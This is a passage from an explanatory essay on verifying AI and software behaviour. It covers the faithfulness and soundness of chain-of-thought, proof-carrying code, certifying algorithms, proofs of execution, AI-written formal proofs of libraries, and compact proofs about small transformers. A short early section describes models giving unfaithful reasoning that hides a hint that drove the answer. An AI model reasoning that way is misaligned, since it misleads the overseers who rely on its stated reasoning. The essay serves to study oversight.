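- How many organs are there in each salt marsh?

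There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees in each marsh, and each has 21 salivary glands. The problems keep numbers small by starting again from 0 after 22, so each manatee has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. Each marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14.

Suppose a model calculates the organs in each manatee by adding the number of *manatees* to the number of ilea. It still gets 21 + 18, because there happen to be as many manatees as glands, and still answers 14. The arithmetic is right, but the argument makes no sense. The checking program catches this because it checks whether each step uses the right quantities.

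The researchers trained a small model on problems with up to 15 operations, using solutions that contained only valid steps. On problems of that length, nearly all its correct answers came with valid steps. On the hardest test problems, with 23 operations, it got 58% right, and 31.6% of those correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and format and, like the manatee example, failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. An overseer who had checked the model's steps only on familiar problems would have trusted it too much on the hardest ones.

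Training on steps from unrelated problems worked much less well than it had in the mazes. The model got 82% of problems of the usual length right, mostly by solving the short ones. On longer problems it got about 17% right, compared with about 15% for always answering zero. So training on irrelevant steps does not always work as well as training on valid ones. But lightly scrambled steps worked about as well as clean ones, even on the longest problems, although none of the resulting solutions passed the check.

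Puduppully and colleagues point out that validity differs from faithfulness. A model may do something sensible internally but write nonsense, or it may write a valid derivation that had no influence on its answer.

### Faithful or unfaithful, sound or unsound

Faithfulness and soundness can be combined in four ways.

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | A model solves a maths problem with correct steps, and its answer depends on them. | A model writes "The professor says C, so the answer is C." It did choose C for that reason, but the right answer is A. |
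| **Unfaithful** | Claude 3.5 Haiku says that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. | A model picks "fish" because of a hint, then argues that fish causes cancer without mentioning the hint. |

To learn how a model produced its answer, an overseer needs faithful reasoning, whether or not it is sound. "The professor says C" accurately describes how the model reached C, even though it is a bad argument for C.

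Faithful reasoning also helps predict the model's behaviour, and unsound examples can be particularly useful. Someone who reads the line about the professor can predict that the model may go wrong whenever a professor is wrong, and can test this on other questions. One chain of thought covers only one input, so it can suggest such tests but not replace them. Unfaithful reasoning is misleading even when it is sound, because it suggests that the model would give the same answer without the influence it leaves out.

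Sound reasoning is enough to answer the correctness question. Anyone who follows the argument about carrying the 1 has good reason to believe that 36 + 59 is 95, however Haiku got there. The argument about fish doesn't help answer any of the three questions, and it may do harm if readers find it plausible.

An overseer can in principle judge whether reasoning is sound by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful takes an experiment, such as changing the hint or deleting part of the reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it changed 87.5% of the time on school maths problems, which suggests that the answers depended on the steps. For Claude Opus 4.6, it changed less than 2% of the time on 486 medical questions.

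Basu and Chakraborty call steps that a model doesn't need "decorative", but their test can't always distinguish an unneeded step from one that repeats information in another step. In one example, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. Claude Opus first reasons from the hearing problem to the drug cisplatin, then describes how cisplatin binds to DNA. Removing either step leaves the answer unchanged, but the remaining step still names the drug. The model might have ignored both steps, or either one might have been enough. A doctor could check the argument without knowing which, but someone investigating how the model reached its answer would need a better experiment.

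Checking soundness also takes expertise, as the jury showed by accepting the null-character argument. The maths checker could do it automatically because its problems had a fixed format and the quantities each step needed were known. But it didn't check whether a step should add those quantities or multiply them, so a solution could pass and still give the wrong answer. Software engineers also had to decide exactly what to check when they wanted to run strangers' programs.

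## Proof-carrying code: programs that arrive with evidence of safety

The problem is most serious when a stranger's program has to run inside an operating system's kernel, the part with unrestricted access to the computer's memory. A faulty program there can crash the machine or read anybody's data. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that such a program should arrive with a proof that it is safe to run. They called this proof-carrying code and tried it on packet filters, small programs that check each packet of data arriving from a network to determine whether an application should receive it. A filter runs on every packet, so people want it inside the kernel, where it is fast.

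### From a safety policy to a checked proof

The kernel's designers begin by publishing a safety policy, which is the specification. For packet filters, it has four rules:

- The filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area.
- It may write only to the scratch area.
- It may only jump forwards, so it can't loop forever.
- It must leave certain registers (the processor's own storage slots) unchanged.

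The policy also lists what is guaranteed when a filter starts, such as where the packet is and that it is at least 64 bytes long.

The simplest filter in the paper accepts every packet in the standard internet format, IP. An Ethernet packet has a code for its format in bytes 12 and 13, counting from 0. Necula and Lee used a DEC Alpha processor, which loads eight bytes at a time, so a filter can load bytes 8 to 15, pick out bytes 12 and 13, and compare them with the code for IP.

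Next, a program called a verification-condition generator works out what must be true for the filter to be safe. It goes through the instructions from last to first and adds a condition for every read and write. If the filter reads memory only once, the result amounts to the claim that, for every packet the filter could receive, the policy allows it to read the eight bytes starting at byte 8.

The supplier of the filter then has to prove that condition:

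1. The policy allows a filter to read eight bytes from any position that is a multiple of 8 and less than the packet's length.
2. The number 8 is a multiple of 8.
3. It is also less than 64, and every packet has at least 64 bytes.
4. So the policy allows the read.

Another filter accepts packets addressed to a particular port, a number that identifies the application they are for. Finding the port is harder because an earlier part of the packet varies in length. The packet contains a number *n* from 0 to 15 that gives this length, and the port starts at byte 4*n* + 16. Usually *n* is 5, so the port starts at byte 36. But someone could send a 64-byte packet in which *n* is 15, putting the port at byte 76, beyond the end of the packet. The supplier can't prove the filter safe unless the filter rules this out, for example by comparing the port's position with the packet's length before reading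 it.

The kernel receives one file containing the filter and the proof. It regenerates the safety condition from the instructions in the file, so the supplier can't substitute an easier one. It then checks that each step of the proof follows from the policy's rules and that the last step is the safety condition. Necula and Lee's checker was about five pages of C. If the proof passes, the kernel runs the filter directly on the processor and never checks it again.

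| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size of file, with proof | Time to check the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 bytes | 0.78 milliseconds |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 bytes | 1.07 milliseconds |
| IP or ARP packets (another format) between two networks | 47 | 1,024 bytes | 2.35 milliseconds |
| TCP packets (a common kind of IP packet) for one port | 28 | 814 bytes | 1.71 milliseconds |

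The proofs were typically about three times as big as the code. Necula and Lee compared the filters' speed with that of three other safe methods, using 200,000 packets recorded on a busy university network. The standard method, the BSD Packet Filter, interprets each filter's instructions and checks them as it goes, and was about ten times slower. The filters with proofs also ran about 25% faster than filters using software fault isolation, which inserts checks into the filter's code, and faster than filters written in Modula-3, a safe programming language.

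Checking the proof delays the start, so proof-carrying code takes time to overtake the alternatives. For the port filter, it overtook the BSD Packet Filter after 1,200 packets, Modula-3 after 10,500 and software fault isolation after 28,000. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so overtaking all three took under half a minute.

### Why the supplier doesn't matter

The kernel's owner doesn't need to know who wrote the filter or whether anyone tampered with it in transit. If an attacker changes the code, the safety condition will usually change too, and the proof will no longer match it. If the altered file still passes the check, the altered filter is safe. A digital signature shows who approved a program, but a reputable company can sign a program that has a dangerous bug.

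It also doesn't matter how the supplier found the proof, and one found by luck would be just as good. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they admitted was a toy. It took 5 to 10 seconds per filter, thousands of times longer than checking the proof, and sometimes could not continue until somebody added a fact such as "a number greater than 0 is at least 0".

The filter's proof covers every packet the filter could receive, whereas the factors 83 and 97 settle only one output, so the proof answers part of the behaviour question. But it covers only the properties the policy mentions. If the programmer of the port filter wrote 4*n* + 14 by mistake, the filter would check the port the packet came from instead of the one it is going to, and would pass on the wrong packets. It would still be just as safe under the policy, and its proof would be almost the same.

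The main practical difficulty was finding proofs, especially for programs with loops. To prove something about a loop, the supplier needs an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Necula and Lee had to write the invariants by hand for a routine of only 39 instructions that calculates a checksum, a number used to detect damaged data. The effort was worthwhile in that case because the routine ran twice as fast as the operating system's own version and its proof took 3.6 milliseconds to check.

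### Seven guests and two tables

Certifying algorithms supply a certificate with each answer instead of one proof about the whole program. A standard example is two-colouring a graph, which means giving each point one of two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

Suppose that someone wants to seat seven guests at two tables without putting any two who have quarrelled at the same table. The guests are the points, the tables are the colours, and these quarrels are the lines:

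Ana–Ben, Ben–Cleo, Cleo–Dev, Dev–Eli, Eli–Ana, Cleo–Fay, Fay–Gus, Gus–Dev.

A program puts Ana at table 1. Ben and Eli have quarrelled with her, so they go to table 2. That forces Cleo and Dev to table 1, but they have quarrelled with each other. The program reports that the seating is impossible.

An ordinary program would stop there, and a doubtful host would have to study its trace or its code. A certifying program goes back from Cleo and Dev to Ana, which takes very little extra work, and prints the ring it finds:

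Ana – Ben – Cleo – Dev – Eli – Ana.

The host can check that these five quarrels are on the list. The guests have to alternate around the ring between tables 1, 2, 1, 2 and 1, so Eli ends up at the same table as Ana, whom he has quarrelled with. The same thing happens in any ring with an odd number of guests. Fay and Gus don't affect this result, and neither would a million other guests.

This check rejects a false "impossible" even if the program has a bug. If a seating plan exists, the quarrels contain no odd ring, so the program has no valid certificate to print. When the answer is "possible", the certificate is the seating plan, which the host checks against the eight quarrels.

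With three tables, a seating plan is still easy to check, but most computer scientists doubt that there is always a short certificate when no plan exists.

### Training a model to supply certificates

A neural network can also learn to produce certificates. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a small language model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 8,051 and 1,079 the answer is 83, and a certificate is the pair of numbers 15 and −2:

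15 × 1,079 − 2 × 8,051 = 16,185 − 16,102 = 83.

A checker confirms that 83 divides both numbers. Any other common divisor must also divide the left-hand side of this equation, and therefore 83, so no common divisor is larger than 83.

When Amit and colleagues trained the model on examples of answers with certificates, it supplied a valid certificate about 60% of the time, even though nearly all its answers were correct. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the training examples raised the rate above 95%. The checker ignores these steps, and it rejects every wrong answer because no valid certificate exists for one. A user can therefore rely on each accepted answer without knowing the model's accuracy, though the model will sometimes fail to supply a valid certificate for a correct answer.

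### Proving which model ran

Cryptographers have developed another kind of certificate for neural networks, the proof of execution. Suppose a company charges for a large model but keeps its weights secret, so it could answer some questions with a cheaper model without customers knowing. It can publish a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. The company can't later find different weights that match the code. With each answer, it supplies a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's question. The customer can check the proof much faster than running the model, and learns nothing about the weights.

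These proofs take a lot of computation to make. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to produce a proof of less than 200 kilobytes for models with 13 billion weights. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that is about a hundred times smaller. Kimi K3 uses eight times as many weights for every token as the 13-billion-weight models have in total.

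A proof of execution certifies the trace. It can show a customer that the company did the calculation, but not that the answer is right. The short-list prime program could supply a valid proof of execution for its wrong answer about 7,921.

It can also make mistakes harder to investigate. zkSecurity, a company that audits such systems, points out that the public part of a proof usually consists of meaningless-looking numbers. If a program misbehaves, outsiders may be unable to work out why, so its developers need to know beforehand that it has no bugs. The proving system may also have bugs. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of its system, SP1 Hypercube. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) later explained how a bug could exist despite this work, which had established strong properties for only some parts of the system.

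### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Proving properties of software used to take so much work that people did it mostly for a few important programs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a C compiler, among the landmarks. Another is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose verification took about 20 person-years.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would change this because they are unusually well suited to writing proofs. If a model makes up nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again. Necula and Lee could make do with a toy theorem prover for the same reason.

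Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem that did this for 123 widely used open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a library on huge numbers of partly random inputs and check for crashes. These tests can't try every input, since there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities for inputs of eight bytes alone. The researchers turned the tests into specifications, and Claude wrote proofs that cover every input up to a size limit.

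EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the terms of the guarantee. Claude proved that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check written into the code), under these conditions:

- The input is smaller than 64 megabytes.
- The program does one thing at a time and includes all the code it needs in a single file.
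- It runs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory.

The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs come to 180 million lines. A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Reading all 180 million lines at one line a second, without a break, would take a person more than five and a half years. Nobody has to read them, because a small program, the core of the proof assistant Rocq, checks them.

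OpenNET reports that Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed, including one in libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. In some cases Claude corrected the code before proving it safe. The proof then applies only to the corrected version, and the old version still has the bug.

The choice of processor matters too. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, with a different version of the standard C library. In the version Anthropic used, the function that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions when compiled for RISC-V. The version Leip's team had to handle has 316, including 45 jumps.

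Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete program on x86, but the proof assumes that the program runs on one specific processor and that Linux never refuses a request for memory. It guarantees how the program ends only if the program gets past its start-up code, and does not rule out a crash before then.

Even within its bounds, a no-crash proof does not rule out a large class of mistakes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely set off the alarms that automatic tools look for. For example, a calendar library that gives every year a 29 February could be proved never to crash. Claude went beyond a no-crash proof for one piece of software, the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib, and proved that it follows the published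 standard for its data format.

Google DeepMind's work also covers properties other than the absence of crashes. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the code behind the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means somebody who steals today's keys can't use them to read yesterday's messages. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines.

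### What someone still has to read

The Signal proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that no checker can check. These lines define the security properties and describe how the processor behaves, and if they are wrong, the other 6.5 million lines may prove something irrelevant. Having to trust only these 26,000 lines is a big improvement on having to trust the whole program, although they take up a lot more than five pages.

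Mistakes in this part can be subtle. One of the rules in Necula and Lee's policy is that adding a number to another and then subtracting it gives back the original. This is always true in ordinary arithmetic, but their processor keeps only the last 64 binary digits of a result, so there it is true only if the original number fits into 64 digits. Their rule includes that condition. Without it, the checker could have accepted a false proof while working as designed.

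When an AI system writes the proofs, people also need to check that it proved the right statement. *Updates* (2026), a post about a collection of AI-written proofs, warns newcomers that a proof can compile and still not be trustworthy. It recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using additional tools to check the finished proofs against them. DeepMind's system similarly accepts a proof only if it matches a specification that people have approved.

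People need to understand a specification before they approve it, and AI systems don't always make that easy. Succinct, the company behind SP1 Hypercube, asked Claude to help turn a cryptography paper into definitions and proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that the definitions took more human effort than the proofs. Claude's first definitions worked but were cluttered, and the team spent most of its time making them readable enough for a person to check every line.

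A program can also fail in places its proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports the results of testing a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors. The tester found two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting code that programs written in the same language depend on.

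I think results like these count against calling something "verified" without naming the property and the part of the system it applies to, but not against verification itself. The part with a proof did very well, and the bugs turned up where an informed person would have looked for them. *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, February 2026) described a dispute over five vulnerabilities that Symbolic Software had reported in Cryspen's cryptographic libraries. Cryspen responded with an article on the strengths and limits of formal verification. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but complains that people mean many different things when they call something formally verified.

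### When nobody can write the specification

All this assumes that somebody can write down what the program is supposed to do. Sometimes that specification needs its own proof. *libshrincs* (2026) describes a digital signature library with a proof that its C code matches a specification. That proof would still hold if the specification described signatures that anyone could forge, so the developers also proved that the specified scheme is secure.

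Much software has no specification. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that Python, one of the most widely used programming languages, has no precise written definition. Its manual covers little of what happens in unusual cases, and in practice "Python" means whatever the program CPython does.

Andrews and Zhang had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and prove things about the copies. Writing the proofs forced the agents to spell out the odd cases and led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that can crash Python or corrupt its memory. But a specification copied from a program includes the program's mistakes, so someone still has to decide which behaviour is wrong.

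Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make a similar point about AI-written proofs in general. They think such proofs are very good at finding bugs but don't yet establish whether the code is correct. As proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make.

This matters more as AI systems write more software. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, says that AI agents leave a gap in people's understanding of the programs the agents write, which creates demand for other ways to ensure the programs are correct. A proof can provide assurance without filling that gap, but people who don't understand a program may also find it hard to say what they should have asked for.

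Medical advice is even harder to specify. A hospital could set a maximum dose of digitalis for a program to recommend, and a supplier could prove that the program never exceeds it, but a program that never recommended digitalis would also pass. The hospital could add a minimum dose, and then exceptions for kidney disease, high calcium and planned surgery, but cardiologists would disagree about the numbers, and some of the numbers would change with the next study. There is no agreed formula for the right dose that a proof could refer to.

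A proof about a neural network may be impractical even when the specification is precise, because the proof has to deal with all the network's weights. Researchers have tried such proofs for picking the largest of four numbers, a task that is easy to specify.

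## A small network that picks the largest of four numbers: proofs of different lengths

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers from different random starting points to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and 8,320 weights, and took less than an hour to train on an ordinary processor. Each saw less than 2.5% of the possible inputs during training, and on average the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

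A computer can try all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, which proves how accurate a network is. But nobody can try every input to a language model, so Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether understanding a network could replace most of this testing.

### Attend to the largest number and copy it

The researchers first worked out what the networks do. The networks give more attention to larger numbers, and increasing a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4, almost regardless of the order of the list. If the input is 10, 50, 53, 20, then 53 gets about 3.4³, or roughly 40, times as much attention as 50, and about 98% of the total.

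The network then copies whatever it attends to, so attention to 53 raises the score for 53 more than for any other answer. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs consist entirely of such numbers. A separate path carries the last number straight to the output but has little effect.

Close numbers are harder for the network. With the input 52, 52, 53, 52, the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention, because the three 52s are close enough to draw the rest.

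Ablation supports this account. When the researchers set the effect of position on attention to zero, average accuracy changed only from 99.92% to 99.93%. This shows that position hardly matters on average, but a proof has to cover every input it makes a claim about.

### A proof made partly of a trace

Each proof in the study has two parts. The first is a general argument that, for any network of this design, a certain calculation on the weights never gives a figure higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is the trace of that calculation on one particular network. If the calculation gives 0.95, the two parts together prove that this network gets at least 95% of inputs right.

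A trace can be part of a justification when an argument shows what it establishes. Without the argument, this network's trace would be just a long list of arithmetic and would prove nothing. The trace is still needed to establish anything about this network in particular, because the argument applies equally to untrained networks that get nearly everything wrong. Similarly, the 24 divisions prove that 8,053 is prime only when combined with the fact that every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root.

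In the brute-force proof, the trace records the network running on all 16,777,216 inputs. The argument is trivial, because accuracy is the share of inputs the network gets right. The traces of the shorter proofs instead record a calculation on the weights, which may never involve running the network.

A proof checker either accepts a packet filter's proof or rejects it, but valid proofs about the small network also differ in how much accuracy they guarantee. One can guarantee at least 95% accuracy and another, about the same network, only 30%. A guarantee of 0% is valid for any network.

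The proofs also have a small gap because the general argument assumes exact arithmetic, while the computer rounds its results. Gross and colleagues expected existing methods to be able to close this gap, but left that for later.

### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The first big reduction in work comes from checking only inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Suppose the input is 10, 30, 50, 20, and someone worries that the network will output 47 instead of 50.

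Each number in the input pushes the network towards 47 or towards 50. Let c(10) be the push from a 10, counted as positive if it favours 47 and negative if it favours 50. Let K be the combined push from the 50 and the final 20. The network prefers 50 if the total is below zero. (A number's share of the attention depends on the other numbers, but allowing for this rescales the total without changing its sign.)

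Now suppose that the network prefers 50 on two simpler inputs: 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20. Then:

K + 2c(10) < 0 and K + 2c(30) < 0.

Adding these and halving the result gives:

K + c(10) + c(30) < 0.

So the network must also rank 50 above 47 on the original input, which the calculation did not need to test. The same reasoning works for the other 62 wrong answers. The position of the numbers has a small effect that this version ignores, so the actual proof assumes the least favourable order.

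There are 87,360 ways to choose a largest number, a last number no bigger than it and a third number smaller than it. Each choice needs only a few checks. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of how many possible numbers there are, in this case 64. It takes about four million times less calculation than brute force and guarantees 95.3% accuracy on average.

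The few missing points are partly due to the calculation being too conservative. If the network failed on 52, 52, 53, 20, the calculation would not count 10, 52, 53, 20 as correct either, even if the network got it right.

The reduction in computation is much bigger for longer lists. With twenty numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, around 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average. Testing a sample of inputs gave a better estimate of the true accuracy, about 99.5%, but could not guarantee anything about inputs outside the sample. The cubic proof covers every input in the groups it certifies, and someone who expects a different mix of inputs can reweight those groups to get a new guarantee.

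### Shorter proofs and looser guarantees

To go further, the researchers had to avoid considering three numbers at a time, and they used their knowledge of attention to do it. Because numbers well below the largest get little attention, the calculation can assume that each does as much damage as any of them could. It can't do this for numbers close to the largest, so it counts inputs that contain them as failures. Requiring a gap of at least 5, for example, would count about 23% of inputs as failures from the start.

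The table compares some of the 102 strategies the researchers tried. The last column counts "unexplained dimensions", which are roughly the numbers the proof still has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them. Brute force requires looking up 64 scores for each of the 16,777,216 inputs, or about 1.1 billion in total. The computation figures and dimension counts are rounded to the nearest power of two.

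| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 141 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,384 |
| Sub-cubic | 2.1 million | 70.2% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2.1 million | 34.9% | 8,192 |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified description of attention | 4.2 million | 67.5% | 4,096 |
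| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,096 |

The shorter proofs generally leave less unexplained, but they also guarantee less. An explanation such as "larger numbers get more attention" leaves out small irregularities in the weights, so the proof has to allow for the errors they might cause.

An ordinary ablation might replace part of a network with zeros, but a proof has to assume the worst possible values for everything it leaves unexplained, which Gross and colleagues call a "pessimal ablation". This can make the guarantee very pessimistic, even when the unexplained part hardly affects the answer, as with the path that carries the last number straight to the output. When the researchers simplified their description of that path and used a crude limit on the resulting error, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%, or 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.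 A better limit, which took about the same amount of computation, gave 63.3%.

Much of the skill therefore lies in not combining worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose that one part of a calculation contributes −*y* and another contributes *y* plus something between 0 and 1, where *y* can be anything from 0 to 63. The total is never below 0. But finding the worst case for each part separately gives −63 for the first (at *y* = 63) and 0 for the second (at *y* = 0), which only shows that the total is at least −63. The averaging trick moves the second part's average for each *y* into the first part, where the two *y*s cancel. The worst cases are then 0.5 and −0.5, which add up to 0. In the sub-cubic proof, this trick raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

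### How small errors compound

The researchers also tried to shorten the part of the proof about attention. The network's attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights together. In the product, one simple pattern, more attention for larger numbers, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Replacing the product with that pattern alone loses little.

Simplifying each table before multiplying would take less computation, but each simplification introduces a small error. When it isn't known how those errors interact, the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they reinforce each other as much as possible. The resulting upper limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof no longer guaranteed anything useful.

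In practice, errors often partly cancel. If 100 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically around 10 in either direction, but without more information about the errors, a proof can only bound the sum at 100 in either direction. More layers usually make this worse, because each can magnify the errors from the layers before it. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors in a real network don't build up.

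The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the study, draws a stronger conclusion. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal", because a proof must account for every way the parts might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. ARC prefers heuristic explanations, which estimate such errors instead of assuming the worst.

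### Is length a fair measure of understanding?

Gross and colleagues propose using their proofs to grade explanations of networks. A good explanation should let someone prove more with less calculation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi like the proposal because it tests accuracy and simplicity together, and simplicity was one of the most important virtues missing from a network's raw trace.

Length alone isn't enough to judge a proof, since proving that a network is at least 0% accurate takes almost no work. It is fairer to compare proofs of similar length. Among those, the researchers found some evidence that more faithful explanations guarantee higher accuracy. When they described attention by a single pattern, the guarantees tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern. Across all the strategies, the relationship reversed, because the strategies that used the most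 understanding also discarded the most detail.

However, a shorter proof may not reflect a better understanding of a particular network. The argument about three distinct numbers applies to any network of this design, so an untrained network has a cubic proof of the same length, though that proof would guarantee much less. The biggest reduction in proof length in the table therefore came mostly from understanding the design rather than from learning what training had put into the weights.

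The researchers also leave the general argument out of the measure and count only the calculation, on the grounds that the weights alone would take up much more space than any reasonable argument. But people who want to understand the network would read the argument, and the paper's appendices contain pages of arguments and no traces.

A loose guarantee can have more than one cause. Gross and colleagues tend to treat it as a sign that something about the network remains to be understood. The copying step in their study fits this view, because they knew that the network copied numbers but couldn't find a much shorter way to prove it. ARC objects that some errors may have no pattern to understand, in which case even a perfect explanation would give a loose guarantee. The study can't show which cause is more common in large networks. The distinction matters less to auditors than to researchers,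 because a guarantee of 30% is of little use to an auditor either way.

### Shuffles and clock arithmetic

Proofs of this kind were soon useful in a disagreement about another small network. Its task was to combine two shuffles of five objects into the single shuffle with the same effect. There are 120 shuffles, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had given different explanations of how networks do this, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, couldn't get a useful guarantee from either explanation.

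They then found structure that both teams had missed and used it to write a new proof. It ran about three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of their 100 networks. For about half the networks, it guaranteed nothing. They inspected those networks and found that many didn't fit the new explanation. In some, for instance, a set of weights varied when it should have been constant.

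Ablation-style tests had exposed such gaps less reliably. Wu and colleagues ran one of the earlier teams' tests on a network that they knew the team's explanation couldn't fit, and the results still supported the explanation. They don't claim that a failed proof refutes an explanation, however. The earlier explanations had identified real features of the networks, and a more skilful proof might have made some use of them.

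The networks that pick the largest number contain only attention, while language models also have layers that process each token separately. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) analyzed one of these layers in networks that add numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours, where 40 + 30 is 11. They found that the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one for each neuron.

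This let them bound the layer's error by looking at each neuron once, without trying all 3,481 pairs of numbers. For the four curves in their main example, they proved upper bounds on the error of 48% to 70% of the typical true value. The actual errors were 3% to 5%. The bounds were much higher because rectangles that are too wide on one part of the curve partly offset narrow ones next to them, and the researchers knew of no efficient way to take this into account.

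*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that three idealised networks for clock arithmetic are almost certain to reach perfect accuracy as the number of neurons grows without limit. This helps explain why the method works, but it doesn't certify any particular trained network.

### What has worked on larger models

Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a network trained to find features that several layers of a model share. The main tests used a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. The proof passes an error limit from one layer to the next:

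error after the layer ≤ *K* × error before the layer + new error,

where *K* is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If *K* were 2 and every layer added a new error of 0.01, the limit would reach about 41 after 12 layers. The method gave useful limits within a single layer of the story-writing model but none for the whole model.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also worked one layer at a time, on GPT-2 and several larger language models. They studied replacement networks like the one Anthropic used to trace 36 + 59. For a given sentence, they calculated a guaranteed limit on how far the replacement could differ from the original if someone swapped words for synonyms. Retraining one of GPT-2's replacements reduced this limit by about 90%.

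Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay in the top 20 after such a swap. Some of this instability seems to come from GPT-2 itself, whose next-token prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was swapped. To verify the whole model, they would have to link the guarantees for separate layers. The ranges of inputs they can handle are still too small for that, by a factor of about five in one example from GPT-2.

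For image-recognition networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses automated verifiers to find circuits guaranteed to agree closely with the full network throughout a region around each chosen image. Circuits found by testing sample images could stop matching the full network after tiny changes to the image. The paper also shows why removing parts one at a time can mislead. Two parts of a circuit may cancel each other out, so that removing either one alone breaks the circuit but removing both does not.

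Another approach is to build networks that are easier to verify. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) did this after attempts to find suitable circuits in already trained networks failed. It checks narrow claims, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short program on a stated set of inputs, and does not try to verify arbitrary language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) reported that proofs of a network's accuracy and methods for finding circuits with guarantees were both still limited to small models.

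## A logic circuit that always outputs TRUE: measuring how much an explanation explains

ARC prefers to estimate the errors in an explanation of a neural network rather than prove limits on them. But when an explanation doesn't have to be a proof, it is harder to say what makes it good. ARC measures how surprising a system's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation, and illustrates this with a small logic circuit.

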